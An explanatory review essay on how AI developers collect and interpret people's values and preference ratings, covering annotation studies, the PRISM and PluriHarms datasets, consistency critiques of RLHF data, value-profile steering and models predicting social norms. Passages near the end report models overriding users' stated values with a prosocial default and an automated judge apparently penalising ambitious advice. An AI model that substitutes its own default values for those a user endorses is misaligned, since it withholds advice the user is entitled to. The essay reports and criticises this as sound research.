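In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 people label the values expressed in 5,211 posts from the X feeds of American users, with a median of six people per post. Annotators scored posts from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values in a newer version of Schwartz's theory. An annotator who saw tradition in a post was interpreting what someone else had written, not claiming that she or most people cared about tradition.

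Annotators disagreed a great deal, even though all of them had completed training and passed a short test. To measure agreement on a post, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by each person's ratings and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

| One person's labels compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
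| Another person's labels | 0.201 |
| The average of everyone else's labels | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on consensus labels | 0.294 |
| A model personalised to that person | 0.334 |

The measure understates agreement. If two people each see only one value in a post, and the values differ, their correlation falls slightly below zero even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. If neither sees any value, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post is excluded. The comparisons between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers. Raw rating differences show a similar pattern. On average, a person's rating of a value was 1.11 points from the consensus, and the consensus-trained model's was 0.76 points away.

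To build the personalised model, Epstein and colleagues had 51 people rate the same 30 posts, then wrote 25 calibration questions from the combinations of post and value on which the raters disagreed most. Every annotator in the main study answered these questions. For each value, a statistical model combined the consensus prediction with an annotator's 25 answers to predict that annotator's own rating.

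Epstein and colleagues report that their personalised model agreed with individuals' ratings 66 percent better than another person's labels did and 28 percent better than the human consensus did. Neither figure isolates the benefit of personalisation, because the model started from GPT-4o's consensus predictions, which already matched individuals better than the human consensus did. Compared with those predictions, agreement rose from 0.294 to 0.334, or about 14 percent. Some of that gain may come from extra data, since the consensus model learned from 600 posts and the personalised one also used ratings of 3,000. Still, the gain was larger for men and for Republicans, which suggests that the consensus had represented them less well.

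A developer who wants to describe how most readers would interpret a post could reasonably use the consensus model. The personalised model is better for filtering one person's feed, although it predicts which values that person will see in a post, not whether they will approve of it. But for 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly annotators held the value helped predict whether they would see it in other people's posts. Labels meant to describe only the posts therefore also carried some information about the annotators' own values.

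## Preference ratings used to train chatbots: PRISM and PluriHarms

Chatbot developers collect ratings of replies and of requests that a chatbot perhaps shouldn't answer. Two public datasets of such ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, also include a good deal of information about each rater. Other researchers have since used both datasets to ask whether the ratings express preferences at all.

### The questions put to raters

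*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models. Up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

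Participants used the slider to give their own reaction and weren't asked what anybody else would think. They had to consider other people's views only when choosing topics, since two of their six conversations had to start on something that people in their community or country would disagree about. Even in those conversations, they rated the reply rather than the disagreement. They might have rated a reply highly because it was accurate, well written or flattering, so a high rating may reveal little about their values.

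Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities are in a chatbot. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, while alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a reply, although in both cases participants were reporting their own views.

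*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of requests rather than replies. Its 100 raters, all in the USA, scored the same 150 messages for potential harm, imagining each time that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. A score of 0 meant completely benign, like a question about the weather in Seattle, and 100 meant maximum potential harm, like a question about how to traffic children. The instructions told raters to place everything else between these examples according to their own values and judgement.

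This asks for a personal judgement more clearly than the PRISM slider does. But harm is partly a question of fact, so two people with the same values could score a message about locks differently if only one of them thinks the information is available in any library.

PluriHarms didn't ask raters to estimate other people's views either, but a language model's estimates of those views helped shape the requests. The model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote eleven versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful. Its instructions suggested ways to make a version worse, such as making more of the public likely to see it as morally wrong. The intended harm levels are therefore partly the model's guess at a perceived norm. They correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings, so they were informative but a poor substitute for asking people.

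If raters followed the instructions, both datasets are evidence of prevailing endorsement, at least among English-speaking online workers. They don't measure a shared expectation.

### Four kinds of response

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether ratings are preferences before deciding how to combine them. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a chatbot with a reward model. The paper distinguishes four kinds of response, with these examples from PRISM.

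| Response | What the rater does | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no view but answers because the task requires it | Rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
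| Measurement artefact | Misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | Rated a reply that only repeated the user's message 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude, perhaps an unsettled one | Rated a chatbot's agreement with a political statement 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Paul Slovic and others developed the idea of constructed preferences. In the standard example, people choose differently when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent mortality rate.

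A constructed preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks reply A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on that person's choices can be defensible. Measurement artefacts are plausible, since *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked how raters read pairs of replies and found that they often skipped the later parts.

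Purely random answers do limited damage to a reward model. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer reply A, which gives a score difference of 1.39. If 30 percent of raters choose at random, A's share falls to 71 percent and the difference to 0.90. The estimated preference for A is then too weak, but A still ranks first. Errors biased in one direction are more serious because they can reverse the ranking. Much of the paper's case therefore depends on showing that inconsistent raters err in a particular direction.

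### Testing for consistency

Someone with a genuine preference should give much the same answer when a researcher repeats the question later, rewords it or reorders the options, and her answers to related questions should be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues propose all four tests but report no results for reordering.

For the test over time, they found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave two scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same message. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

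These cases show that such inconsistencies happen, but not how often, because the paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues classified every inconsistency about greetings and thanks as a non-attitude, but their main criterion for a non-attitude was that the content gave people no plausible basis for a preference. The PRISM raters also saw several replies at once, and the analysis didn't hold the other replies constant. A polite "Hi there!" might deserve 100 beside three worse greetings and 50 beside three better ones.

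PluriHarms contains no repeated messages, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar ones. They considered three pairs equivalent, and in 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons a rater scored the two messages more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the request. The difference is hard to defend, although the second version referred to maximising power output, which a hurried reader might take for ordinary engineering.

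The paper's broader figure for PluriHarms, that 36 percent of comparisons were inconsistent, is too high because it counts every difference of at least 15 points across all seven pairs (240 of 673), including four pairs where one message was more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 comparisons, the rater gave the higher score to the message the researchers considered worse, which they classify as consistent in a later analysis.

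Careless raters could explain some of the rest, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks. The PluriHarms raters also seem to have paid attention. Li and colleagues excluded the eight who failed a check, and the remaining raters gave an average of 92 to clearly harmful control messages and 7 to clearly benign ones.

Li and colleagues also have evidence that the ratings are not mostly noise. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's ratings, it predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Some of this improvement may come from learning that a person scores everything high or low. But when the model was given only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, it did better if they were for messages similar to the one whose rating it had to predict.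 Similar messages gave no consistent advantage with group averages, so individuals' ratings must carry some information about their particular views.

### A survey of 15 people

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a survey to see whether rewording also matters outside these datasets. Fifteen people rated two pairs of equivalent messages for harm. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair.

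Two participants (about 13 percent) moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair. This is difficult to reconcile with the reported mean and standard deviation, which imply average shifts of about 26 points for one pair and 10 for the other. Even if those two people had moved by 99 points on the first pair and the other thirteen by 14, the average would have been only 25. The survey, which the paper describes as small and not a controlled experiment, adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

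The survey also reworded the original tasks. For PRISM-style items, it asked "How much do you prefer this response?", though "prefer" is odd when there is only one response. For harm, it asked "Would an accurate and helpful response be harmful in the real world?" This omits the PluriHarms instruction to use one's own values, so it sounds more like a request for a factual prediction. Neither question is about what most people would say.

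### Dropping inconsistent raters

The calculations explained in the appendix support smaller effects than the abstract reports. According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. A flip rate that high would mean that a developer's choice of raters decides almost one label in five.

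Three language models first sorted the PluriHarms messages into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater, and each theme in which she had rated at least five messages, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of her scores were picked at random

They divided the raters at the median of this ratio. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of the other half. Because the halves are about the same size, the overall average lies about midway between them, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

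To study majority labels, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a message harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. On 17 of the 150 messages, or 11.3 percent, panels of consistent raters gave a different label from panels drawn from all raters. Panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 percent, which may be the source of the published figure, but the researchers don't say. Dropping the inconsistent raters would change only the 17 labels.

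A more basic problem is that the ratio measures how much scores vary within a theme, and Li and colleagues designed the messages to vary in harm. For example, two invented raters might score four requests based on examples given to DeepSeek-V3.

| Request | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| How locks work | 10 | 90 |
| How to pick a lock without leaving a trace | 90 | 90 |
| How to write a fair product review | 10 | 40 |
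| How to write fake reviews that ruin a café | 90 | 40 |

Rater A distinguishes curiosity from burglary but has a ratio of 1.5, which counts as worse than random. Rater B reacts only to the topic and has a perfect ratio of 0. Rater B is also stricter on average (65 versus 50) because he treats a harmless question about locks as dangerous.

Real raters with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters tend to be more permissive. But the same correlation could appear if some people judge each request separately while others react to alarming topics, even if everyone would give exactly the same scores the next day. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove the more discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

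It could also remove some groups more than others. Li and colleagues found that raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower harm scores, while those with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ones. Most of the variation in scores came from differences between the messages, and raters' traits explained only about 2 percent of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that demographic and psychological traits barely predict the inconsistency ratio. But they also estimate that women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, about half the standard deviation between raters. If that estimate is right, dropping the less consistent half of raters would remove roughly 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men. The analysis included only 97 raters, so the real difference could also be zero. Even if the filter treats every demographic group alike, it changes which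 opinions remain because it removes permissive raters more often than strict ones.

### What a steady rating can hide

Suppose a rater finds a tasteless joke harmless but scores its harm at 80 because she assumes most people would object. She will probably give the same score next month, or if the researcher rewords the question. If she rates other jokes the same way, her answers will also be consistent with each other. She would pass all of these consistency tests, but the learner would still record a perceived norm as her personal endorsement.

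A rater with no view of her own could also answer with what she assumes everyone thinks. Her ratings would then pass the consistency tests and look like genuine preferences, while a rater who was torn might fail. Filtering for consistency could therefore increase the share of perceived norms in the data, although neither dataset shows whether this happens.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. In their example, one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They recommend statistical checks for questions that work differently in different groups, and interviews about how raters interpret the criteria. The statistical checks wouldn't detect a perceived norm that all groups report in the same way, but interviews could if the interviewer asked raters whose views their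 ratings expressed.

### Changing answers through the interface, training and wording

Raters may also choose their answers to teach the machine how to behave. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. Such answers describe how raters want a machine to behave, which may be stricter or kinder than the behaviour they accept from people.

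In their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the preferences people stated without changing what they wanted. Participants compared short stretches of driving in a simple game, where the driver loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Participants could reasonably compare the stretches by adding up the points earned so far, or by judging how good the driver's decisions were, given where the car needed to go.

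The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the goal is 10 moves away. Car A makes three moves away from it and picks up a coin, for −2 points, while car B makes three moves towards it, for −3. Under the first method, car A leads by one point, and the reward-model formula predicts that 73 percent of choices will favour it. Car A is now 13 moves from the goal, however, and if there are no more coins, it can finish with at most 35 points, while car B can finish with 40. Under the second method, car A therefore trails by five points, and the formula predicts that less than 1 percent of choices will favour it. A developer who assumed the wrong method would misread what the participants wanted, even if all of them wanted to win.

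The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use a particular method. Showing participants the relevant totals brought their choices close to it, and so did training them to use it. Changing only the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only for some methods and settings. When participants had to apply their training in a new domain, they no longer conformed to one of the methods, possibly because the task was too tiring.

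This suggests that adding "answer for yourself" to the instructions may not be enough. Raters probably need practice with examples where their own view and the perceived norm differ, and they may need it again when the subject changes. The evidence comes from a driving game rather than from chatbots. Because the game had a known scoring system, the researchers could check whether people followed the method, which isn't possible with private values.

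If a developer trains raters to use her own definition of harm, their scores will become more consistent, but they will also increasingly reflect her definition. She could avoid this by training them only in whose view to report. PluriHarms would be a good dataset for testing how much that instruction matters. Half of a new group of raters could score its messages by their own values, and the other half by the values of most Americans.

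## Language models trained on people's own statements of their values

Even if raters sincerely report their own values, a model trained on their answers may learn only to fill in questionnaires as they do. Developers usually also want the training to change how the model judges disputes or gives advice. Researchers can test whether it does by training a model on questionnaire answers and then giving it a different task.

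### Training on questionnaire ratings

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Survey-to-Behavior* that such training produced "substantial shifts" in how models behaved on other tasks. They made a weaker claim in a revised version, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, which says that the effect depends on the model, the value and how the questionnaire describes the value.

The researchers worked with three small open models and 594 short descriptions of Schwartz's ten values, which they turned into 16,000 differently worded questions. Each model first rated every description from 1 to 6, and its most common rating became its baseline. The researchers then chose one value, changed all its ratings to 1, left the other nine at their baselines and fine-tuned the model on the result. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the unchanged ratings.

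These profiles weren't based on human answers, so the study tests whether questionnaire training works as a method, not whether a model trained on a person's answers would act as that person wants. The change was also larger than most real answers would require, since even power, which ranked last in Elster and colleagues' American panel, averaged about 3.

The training changed the models' questionnaire answers. On descriptions they had not seen, ratings for the chosen value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, while ratings for the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56.

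To measure behaviour, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, GPT-4o labelled the main value at stake and the verdict expected from someone who cares less about that value. In one example, a woman who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. The main value is security, and the expected verdict is that she was wrong to refuse. The score adds 1 for each unit of probability the model moves onto the expected verdict, 0.5 for the neutral verdict and −1 for the opposite verdict.

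| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Universalism | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Weighted average | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

These percentages can be double the underlying shift in probability. Moving 10 points from the opposite verdict to the expected one scores 20 percent, so Qwen3's average could reflect a shift of only 9 points. More than half of that average comes from security. Without it, Qwen3 would average 9.5 percent and Llama 10.2. Still, plain ratings worked better than the two alternatives the researchers tried, which averaged between −3.6 and 1.2 percent. One of these trained the model on comparisons between statements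 for and against a value.

Conformity is the most instructive failure, because the ratings fell as intended but the verdicts didn't shift to match. About three quarters of the conformity descriptions used words of restraint, such as "follow" and "obey". When GPT-4o rewrote them in more active terms, the conformity score became positive in all three models. When it rewrote the universalism descriptions in terms of restraint, Qwen3's universalism score went from 14.6 to −11.8 percent. The rewriting may have altered the meaning somewhat, but the result points to a risk in training on human questionnaires, because a model could learn opposite lessons from two descriptions of the same value that a person might agree with equally.

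Raising a value to 6 moved verdicts by 0.6 to 3.6 percent in the intended direction, a weaker effect than lowering it to 1. The models already rated most values highly, so there was little room to raise them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to models, describes a social desirability bias in their self-reports, which may partly explain the high ratings.

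The researchers also had the models play text adventures that reward reaching goals and record harmful or power-seeking choices. Lowering the achievement rating reduced the game score in all three models. Lowering the power rating had mixed effects, and Llama's measured power-seeking went up. The questionnaire described power as legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, which differs considerably from what the games counted as power-seeking. A low power rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid seeking power.

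### Steering with real people's profiles

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used questionnaire answers from a representative sample of 959 Americans. They chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's newer theory. They then had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict.

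Their method picks the values that matter for each request. A classifier gives every value a relevance score r of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method computes

s = u × r

where u is how far the person rates the value above or below her own average. The two values with the highest s become the targets. Take an invented user who asks whether to accept a promotion that would leave a struggling colleague without help. His u is +0.8 for achievement, +1.2 for power and −0.9 for benevolence, and the classifier rates their relevance at 1, 0.5 and 1. The products are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.9, so the prompt tells the model to favour achievement and power and to give benevolence less weight.

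The table shows the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation compares the person's ranking of the relevant values with how strongly GPT-4o-mini found each one in the reply. GPT-4o scored the logic from 1 to 5.

| What the model had to go on | Correlation with the profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The whole value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
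| The two target values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Target values, plus changes to the model's internal activations | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Target values, plus fine-tuning for each value | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details were almost useless, which is a good reason to ask individuals about their values rather than infer them from their group. Selecting two relevant values worked better than supplying all 19.

However, language models wrote the scenarios, chose the relevant values and judged the replies, so the correlations could partly reflect agreement between models. When 51 people rated some of the replies, they saw the target values only a little more strongly in the personalised ones (4.62 against 4.44 on a six-point scale), even though the correlation was nearly three times as high with personalisation. That test used only the prompting method, and readers might notice a larger difference after fine-tuning.

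### When the sincere answers aren't prosocial

With every method, the models' replies matched people who put care for others first better than people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call these self-enhancement values the hardest to steer towards, and suspect that default training makes the models cautious and prosocial.

They sorted users into 19 groups by top value, and their figures suggest that some groups ended with lower correlations mostly because they started lower. Under the strongest steering method, the group that ended lowest rose from −0.04 to 0.41, a gain of 0.45, while the group that ended highest rose from 0.24 to 0.61, a gain of 0.37.

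The man with the promotion would therefore answer honestly and still get advice that leans towards his colleague. If the service tells him that the advice reflects his values, he may believe it. He might also learn to exaggerate, rating power at 6 to get the replies that suit a 4, and his questionnaire would then no longer sincerely report his values.

A developer could defend the lean toward prosocial values by arguing that advice affects people who never filled in a questionnaire, such as the colleague. That is a reason to refuse to help a user harm her, but a poor reason to discount ambition in general, since most requests for career advice harm nobody. Prosocial values are a sensible default for an anonymous user because they fit what most people say about themselves. Once a user has said he holds different values, applying the default replaces the values he endorses with the ones most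 people endorse.

Automated judges could make this worse. In the prompting-only condition, GPT-4o rated advice based on personal values slightly lower for logic than advice based on social ones (3.68 against 3.86). Human readers gave the fine-tuned replies 3.88 for logic, while GPT-4o gave them 3.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the judge may be penalising the values rather than the reasoning. If a developer used such a judge as a reward model, training could gradually remove the advice that ambitious users asked for.

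### Whose answers the models give by default

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with the 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The survey covers 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers selected 47 questions on values and opinions, put each to every model 20 times in English and took the most common answer. For each person and question, they calculated

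score = 1 − (steps between the two answers) / (number of possible answers)

and averaged it over the questions that all ten models had answered. The averages ranged from 0.581, for GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium, to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7.

A score of 0.581 doesn't mean agreement on 58 percent of questions, because the measure rewards choosing the middle option. If people spread their answers evenly over five options, a model that always chose the middle would score 0.76, one that answered at random 0.68, and one that always chose the same end 0.60. Real answers aren't spread evenly, so these figures are only illustrative. Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which have the highest scores, are also the two models that the researchers single out for often choosing the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues conclude that the absolute scores mean little, but that the differences between groups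 hold up.

Models were closer to people who were richer, better educated, less religious and more interested in politics. The widest gap between countries was 0.09, with Swedes scoring above Bulgarians, or about half a step on a question with six options. Muslims scored 0.035 below average, the largest shortfall of any social group. Differences in education, income and similar factors didn't account for the gaps between countries. Some of the group differences probably come from questions about gender equality and gay rights, where most models either refused to answer or supported equal rights.

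The 47 questions also mix different kinds of answer. Twenty-one are Schwartz portraits, which ask what the respondent personally endorses. Others ask for beliefs about other people, such as whether most people try to be fair or look out for themselves, and how likely large numbers of people are to cut their energy use. If a Bulgarian answers that people mostly look out for themselves and a model answers that they mostly try to help, the two answers may reflect the same values and differ only in beliefs about how people behave. Where respondents misjudge their own population, a model would even lose points for describing it accurately.

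For most of the models, a person's country explained much less of the score on the portraits alone than of the score on the full set of questions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with a different survey, the World Values Survey. It finds that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values and attributes this to current alignment practice.

### A portrait drawn from conversation

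A developer could also skip the questionnaire and infer values from what people talk about. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal contacts and had them chat with a bot called Day for up to several weeks. Day behaved like a curious friend, and its instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent 159 messages on average, about work, food, games and family. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire on their behalf, and the researchers compared its answers with the participant's own.

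The two sets of value scores correlated at about 0.58. They matched exactly in 30 percent of cases and came within one point, on the six-point scale, in 64 percent. Random answers would match exactly 17 percent of the time and come within one point 44 percent of the time. A stricter baseline would be a program that gave everybody the same typical profile, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, because its scores would also correlate with most people's answers without using any information about them.

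In another part of the study, participants read unlabelled replies to questions about wealth, community and their own lives, and rated how much each reply sounded like them on a scale from 0 to 100. Replies based on the chats averaged 77, those based only on the 19 scores from the person's questionnaire averaged 73, and those based on random values averaged 51. This is direct evidence that a model given someone's stated values can take positions that person recognises as their own, although participants were judging tone and content together.

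Participants also compared two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one produced by the machine, without knowing which was which. Five of the 20 preferred the machine's chart. About ten would have preferred it if nobody could tell the two apart, so most people did recognise themselves in the chart based on their own answers.

### Which portrait is wrong

When the charts differ, the participants' explanations suggest errors in both. One woman who preferred the machine's chart realised that she had misread several questions. Another said that Koreans like her tend to pick middle answers. Centring her scores wouldn't correct this, because they would stay just as close together.

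In other cases the model was clearly wrong. It scored one man at 2 for caring about his country's security, though he had given himself a 5, because the subject had never come up. Across the group, it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. One participant noticed that on subjects he hadn't discussed, it ranked technology and mathematics above everything else. Such a guess is based more on the model's picture of people like him than on anything he said, so it resembles a perceived norm more than a personal endorsement.

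A model's rating of a person's values can differ from the person's own without either being wrong, because the person may be rating what they endorse while the model's rating reflects what they do. One woman rated her concern for nature at 5, and the model rated it at 2. She found the 2 fair, since she cares about nature but does little for it.

The person's own verdict isn't conclusive, because the machine's explanations may sway it. The man with the score of 2 for security seemed to accept the reasoning when he read it, saying that he just doesn't think about the subject. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, report that several participants revised their view of themselves on the spot, and that the same man wondered whether the machine had found "what I really believe versus what I want". The blind comparison is better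 evidence, because participants made it before they read the reasoning. Even so, *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) classes the toolkit behind the study as a way of probing people's perceptions rather than a validated measure of them.

If a system is meant to learn the values people endorse, their own answers should normally take precedence over a machine's description of their values. That description is most useful for finding questions to ask again. A developer could repeat those questions later in different words, without showing people the machine's reasoning.

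### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed a different way of collecting values, called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot first interviews people about a specific situation. The interview is meant to get past slogans to what a person pays attention to when she chooses well, and the chatbot writes the result on a short card. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one card's value to another's in that situation, and judge whether the person became wiser.

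In the invented firm, one employee might attend to whether the manager sees her leave, and another to whether colleagues will have to finish her work. If 60 of 80 people judge that it is wiser to shift attention from the manager to the colleagues when a deadline is close, the graph gets an arrow between the two cards, with 75 percent agreement. The researchers count people's own judgements, not their estimates of what others think, so the graph measures prevailing endorsement of comparisons between values rather than of the values themselves.

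A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Of these participants, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, even though nobody had labeled these people experts.

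Satisfaction with a process is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may like a patient interviewer whatever it writes down. The word "wiser" may also lead people to give answers that sound good, and a story written to show someone growing can make almost any change look like progress. Asking some participants about the same change in reverse would help check for this.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman also didn't train a model on the graph, so their trial can't show whether a model would learn to follow it. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), they and other researchers later argued that institutions, as well as AI systems, need richer descriptions of what people value than lists of preferences provide.

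## Language models asked to predict everyday norms and climate opinion

A developer who wants to know a group's norms could ask a language model what people would say instead of surveying them. Two research teams have checked such predictions against large surveys. One team asked models to predict the average of people's own judgements about everyday behaviour, such as reading in church. The other asked for the average of people's guesses about how many others would pay to fight climate change. In the invented firm, the right answer is 70 percent for the first kind of question and 40 percent for the second.

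### Predicting the average rating

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that pair each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or flirting at a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings, and the researchers treated their average as the norm.

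They then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give each scenario, to two decimal places. Its estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the human averages (R² = 0.89) and were off by 0.68 points on average. The researchers also compared each participant's own ratings with these averages, and all 555 participants had a larger average error than GPT-4.5.

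OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2025, so Strimling and colleagues repeated the test with three newer models. The last column of the table shows the results with the models' estimates rounded to whole numbers, because participants could give only whole numbers.

| Model | Average miss (points) | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
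| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest R² (0.91) and was slightly better than GPT-4.5 at predicting which scenarios people find more appropriate, but its predicted ratings had a larger average error.

The models also shared some of their mistakes. All four overestimated how appropriate people find kissing at the movies, by 1.5 to 3 points, and underestimated how appropriate they find mumbling there, by 2 to 3 points. On the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, the other three models erred in the same direction in 24 of 30 cases. Averaging several models would therefore keep much of the error, just as averaging annotators who share a misperception would. Some of these errors may come from the wording of the scenarios. Three models rated reading in church too low, and Strimling and colleagues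 suspect that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture.

### Knowing the mean and missing it anyway

The comparison with people is seriously flawed because the models predicted an average, while the participants gave their own ratings. A participant who knew exactly what Americans think on average could still score badly because she disagreed with it.

Suppose five people rate eating on a bus at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and all five know that the average is 5. Their own ratings miss that average by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points, or 1.6 on average. A model that predicts 5.7 misses by 0.7, so it scores better than four of the five people, even though they know the exact average. If the researcher had asked them to predict the average, all five would have had an error of zero.

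These invented ratings have a standard deviation of 2, which is also about right for the real data. Strimling and colleagues report a median standard error of 0.32 for the averages, and with 40 ratings per scenario that implies a standard deviation of 0.32 × √40, or about 2. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the average miss for someone who gives her own view is

2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.6

The fifth person in the example beat the model because her own view happened to match the average. Over 50 scenarios, that kind of luck mostly evens out. If each person's ratings vary independently around the true averages, the participants' scores will cluster around 1.6 with a standard deviation of only about 0.17. GPT-4.5's score of 0.68 is more than five standard deviations below that, so we would expect it to beat practically everyone even if every participant knew all 555 averages exactly. A model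 that missed by 1.2 points would still beat about 99 percent of them. Real participants vary more, since some people rate everything high or low, but the calculation shows that the percentages are little evidence of who understands the norms better.

Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, calls the contest between language models and humans rigged in favour of humans, because what humans typically say defines the right answers. That would be true if one person's opinion represented everyone's, but the target is an average, and a person who gives her own opinion isn't trying to predict it.

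The average error is more useful to a developer than the ranking. Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of their individual differences, so the expected error falls from about 1.6 points for one person to 1.6/√6, or about 0.65, for six. GPT-4.5 was therefore about as accurate as a panel of six Americans who each gave their own view. That is impressive for such an inexpensive method, although a panel of 40 would have an expected error of only about 0.25. The model also gave only an average, while prevailing endorsement is a distribution. An average of 4.5 could mean that nobody feels strongly or that half the country would answer 0 and the other half 9.

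### Do people rate the norm or their own view?

Strimling and colleagues anticipate the objection. They argue that a rating of social appropriateness is more a report of how the rater perceives a shared cultural standard than a personal preference. If so, every participant was already estimating the norm, so missing it by 1.6 points is a real error and the comparison is fair. They concede that the two tasks differed and suggest that future research give people and models the same task.

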